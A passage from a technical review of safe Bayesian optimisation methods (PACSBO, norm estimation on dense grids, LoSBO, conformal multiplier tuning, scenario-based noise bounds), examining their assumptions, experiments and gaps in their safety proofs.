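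Tokmak and colleagues illustrate the method with a function of norm 1. The check accepts norm estimates above 5.71 after 5 readings, above 2.96 after 20 and above 1.71 after 50. Some functions of norm 8 also pass through the same first five points, and the check would accept an estimate just above 5.71 for them too. The check depends most on the user's choices at the start of a run, when the data are least informative. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a function with a very large norm can violate the assumption when there are few readings.

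PACSBO also calculates separate norm bounds for the region spanned by the readings, for a slightly larger region and for the whole domain. A function's norm on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole, so a local bound can be smaller and still valid if unstable settings make f rough far from the seed.

In simulations with a function of norm 2, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt with B = 10. In another test, SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe settings while PACSBO stayed safe. Both comparisons gave SafeOpt a bound that was wrong by a factor of five, so they do not show how PACSBO compares with SafeOpt using a reasonable guess. In the second test, the random functions were also too small for the theorem to apply, and safety depended on the neural network alone.

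Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two controller gains of a Furuta pendulum, which balances on the end of a rotating arm, and had no failures in 15 samples. In their experiments, they accepted a 10 per cent chance that each norm estimate would be too low, and PACSBO makes new estimates at every step. They leave a proof of safety for the whole run to future work.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) groups PACSBO and its 2025 successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, with methods that treat f as random. On this reading, the artificial functions act as a prior, and the objection to Bayesian guarantees for a single machine applies again. Wenzel and colleagues also write that they know of no earlier estimation method that is both reliable and theoretically well founded. This judgement carries some weight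 because Tokmak was lead author on both PACSBO and its successor.

### Estimating the norm from dense, exact readings

Wenzel and colleagues instead propose a method that uses exact readings on a series of increasingly dense grids. As the grid gets denser, the smallest norm compatible with the readings rises towards the norm of f. If the kernel has finite smoothness, as Matérn kernels do, and f is somewhat smoother than membership of the kernel's space requires, the gap between the two norms shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. Here h is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest reading.

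They fit the curve c − c′h^b to the squared norms from the successive grids and use √c as the estimate. A second version, which is meant to give an upper bound, estimates how quickly the change from one grid to the next shrinks and sums the remaining changes as a geometric series.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both versions with up to 513 readings in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Where they could calculate the exact norm, the estimates were within 0.6 per cent of it. They state that the second version always gave an upper bound, but their table contains an exception. For sin(2πx) with the roughest of the three kernels, the estimate is 4.49873 and the exact norm is 4.49880. A tiny margin would cover the difference, but the estimate is evidently not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The theory applies in the limit of an infinitely dense grid, and they call its use on finite grids partly heuristic.

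The larger obstacle for safe optimisation is that the method needs noise-free readings from everywhere in the domain, all of which must be safe to take. Wenzel and colleagues have in mind tasks such as replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, where a computer can evaluate the original as often as necessary. In their chemical reactor example, the estimated norm was 46, and the resulting error bound held at all of the roughly 10,000 test points. On the drone, a dense grid would include the positive gains that crash it. An experimenter could estimate the norm from a flight simulator instead, but would have to assume that the real drone's response is no rougher than the simulated one. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel, because the necessary theory does not yet exist for it.

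### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm at all. Their algorithm LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E that the noise never exceeds. After a reading y at a setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof uses no probability, kernel or multiplier. Noise can raise the reading by at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E. f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h. A certified setting stays safe because f does not change.

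The experimenter now uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next, and can therefore change the multiplier or refit the kernel during the run without affecting safety. Fiedler and colleagues use a multiplier of 2 in their experiments with LoSBO, where a poor choice can only make the search less efficient.

In the running example, a norm of 10 limits the slope to 10 per length-scale. With L = 10 and E = 0.26, a reading of 1 at the seed lets LoSBO certify settings within 0.074 length-scales of it. If the experimenter knows that the slope is at most 2, L can be 2 and the distance rises to 0.37. LoSBO therefore gains most when f is much less steep than the norm bound allows, and an unnecessarily large L makes it as cautious as a large B makes SafeOpt. LoSBO also uses each reading separately, so it cannot average out noise by repeating a setting.

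Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt on the same 100 functions as before:

| Algorithm | Runs that did not start | Runs with an unsafe trial | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 90.90% |

LoSBO also did slightly better than SafeOpt with a constant multiplier of 2, although Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit. They did this to avoid false alarms. A setting just above the threshold is safe but can give a reading below it, which might prompt an operator to stop the experiment.

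The test conditions suited LoSBO. The noise never exceeded 0.01, so averaging would have brought little benefit. Both algorithms received an L taken from the true function, and Real-β-SafeOpt also received the exact norm. This made the comparison fair, but a practitioner would have to guess these values.

LoSBO has no proof that it will explore everything it could safely reach. SafeOpt's proof requires the same intervals to govern both safety and exploration, and LoSBO separates the two. If an interval is too narrow and lies below the true function, the algorithm may never measure a setting that would have enlarged the safe set, because it may not recognise that setting as a possible expander. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but did not see any in their experiments. They point out that with LoSBO the user can raise the multiplier if exploration stalls.

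The safety guarantee also rests on an assumption that cannot be verified. In the PACSBO paper, Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are usually unknown too. As with the norm, finite data give only a lower bound on L, because f could be steeper between readings. Fiedler and colleagues defend replacing B with L because engineers can interpret a limit on the rate of change and relate it to what they know about a system. That is an advantage over B, but it does not help with every system. When the drone's nonlinear controller crashed, the tracking score dropped abruptly, and an L large enough to allow for that drop might have permitted almost no exploration.

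For problems with too many parameters to use a grid of candidates, the same paper presents a version called LoS-GP-UCB. Its safe set is a collection of balls around measured settings. The algorithm searches each ball separately for the setting with the highest upper bound, so it needs no grid and keeps the same safety guarantee.

### Adjusting the multiplier after unsafe trials

Online conformal prediction adjusts intervals according to how often they have failed so far. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses it to choose the multiplier without assuming anything about f except that the seed is safe. In return, the user has to accept a share α of unsafe trials, which can be small but not zero.

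In the version for noise-free safety readings, the algorithm keeps a running score D. After each trial it sets

D_{t+1} = D_t + η(e_t − a)

where e_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size and a is an internal target. The multiplier rises with D. Adding up all T updates gives

share of unsafe trials = a + (D_{T+1} − D_1)/(ηT)

so the algorithm controls the share by keeping D from growing. It can always do so, because an infinite multiplier leaves only the seed in the safe set. If the multiplier becomes infinite whenever D reaches 1, then D never exceeds 1 + η, and the share of unsafe trials is at most a + (1 + η − D_1)/(ηT). The user chooses a so that this limit equals α.

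With 30 trials, α = 10 per cent, η = 1 and D starting at 0, the internal target a is 1/30. If the first two trials are unsafe, D rises to 1.93. Each safe trial lowers it by only 0.033, so the algorithm has to spend the remaining 28 trials at the seed, which preserves the guarantee but ends the optimisation.

The guarantee also requires little of the intervals. An algorithm that tried settings at random until it used up its allowance, then returned to the seed for good, would meet the same limit. The Gaussian process still matters for the performance of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, because it now affects how much the search achieves before the allowance runs out.

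Noise can make an unsafe trial look safe, so the algorithm needs an extra margin before it counts a trial as safe. Zhang and colleagues assume a known limit on how often the noise raises a reading by more than a given amount. In the running example, a margin of 0.34 gives a 99 per cent probability that none of 30 unsafe trials would pass as safe. The limit on the share of unsafe trials then holds with that probability.

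The method removes the assumptions about the norm and the kernel, but it no longer aims for hard safety. A 10 per cent limit on unsafe flights allows three in 30.

### Sampling the noise instead of bounding its tails

The noise level R is also an assumption, and some sensors produce large errors more often than any sub-Gaussian constant allows. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, require only a way of drawing random samples from the noise distribution. Before using a reading, their algorithm draws many samples and takes the largest absolute value as the noise bound ε̄_t for that step. With regulariser λ, the multiplier is

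B + √(κ_t/λ) · √(ε̄_1² + … + ε̄_t²)

where κ_t, the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹, is always below 1. With their settings and a single measured function, the algorithm draws 71 samples at the first step and 158 at the hundredth.

The drawback is that the multiplier grows with the square root of the number of readings, because the formula allows for the worst combination of all the errors. In the running example, with normal noise and all readings at the seed, it is typically about 12.6 after one reading, 19 after ten and 39 after a hundred. The multiplier based on the information actually gained is 13.7, 14.0 and 14.3 for the same numbers of readings.

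This growth also affects the proof that the search eventually finishes. As with StageOpt, the proof requires t/(β_t²γ_t) to reach a certain size. If β_t² grows in proportion to t, that ratio falls as γ_t rises, so a run that has not met the condition early may never meet it. Tokmak and colleagues suggest that β_t can grow as fast as √t, but the condition requires slower growth.

The safety proof also has a gap. With high confidence, the noise at each step has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding its bound. The proof treats all the bounds as holding together with a probability of 90 per cent, which does not follow. If each of 100 independent errors has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that none does is about 0.003 per cent. The multiplier is probably still wide enough for normal noise, because only the sum of squared errors has to stay below the sum of squared bounds.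 For heavy-tailed noise, a single extreme error can dominate the sum. Limiting the chance of exceeding the bound to 0.1 per cent at each of 100 steps would close the gap. That would take about 16,600 samples at the last step, which is little work if the noise has a standard distribution.

In one experiment, the noise followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution whose scale depended on the setting. The new algorithm stayed safe, while a conventional one tried an unsafe setting. But Tokmak and colleagues gave the conventional algorithm a noise level of R = 0.00001, although the typical noise over most of the domain was thousands of times larger. The failure may therefore have come from the wrong noise level rather than the heavy tails.

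The method replaces a limit on the tails with a noise distribution that the experimenter has to know or learn from data, but it still assumes the norm bound. In a step taken from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, it also uses the norm instead of the Lipschitz constant to limit how far f can change between settings. A norm bound that is too small therefore makes both the intervals and the slope limit too optimistic. Tokmak and colleagues used a norm of 1 in all their experiments. They had scaled the synthetic functions to have that norm, but could not do this for the simulated robot arm, which they tuned over 200 trials. No trial was unsafe, but the paper does not explain why 1 should be an upper bound for the arm.
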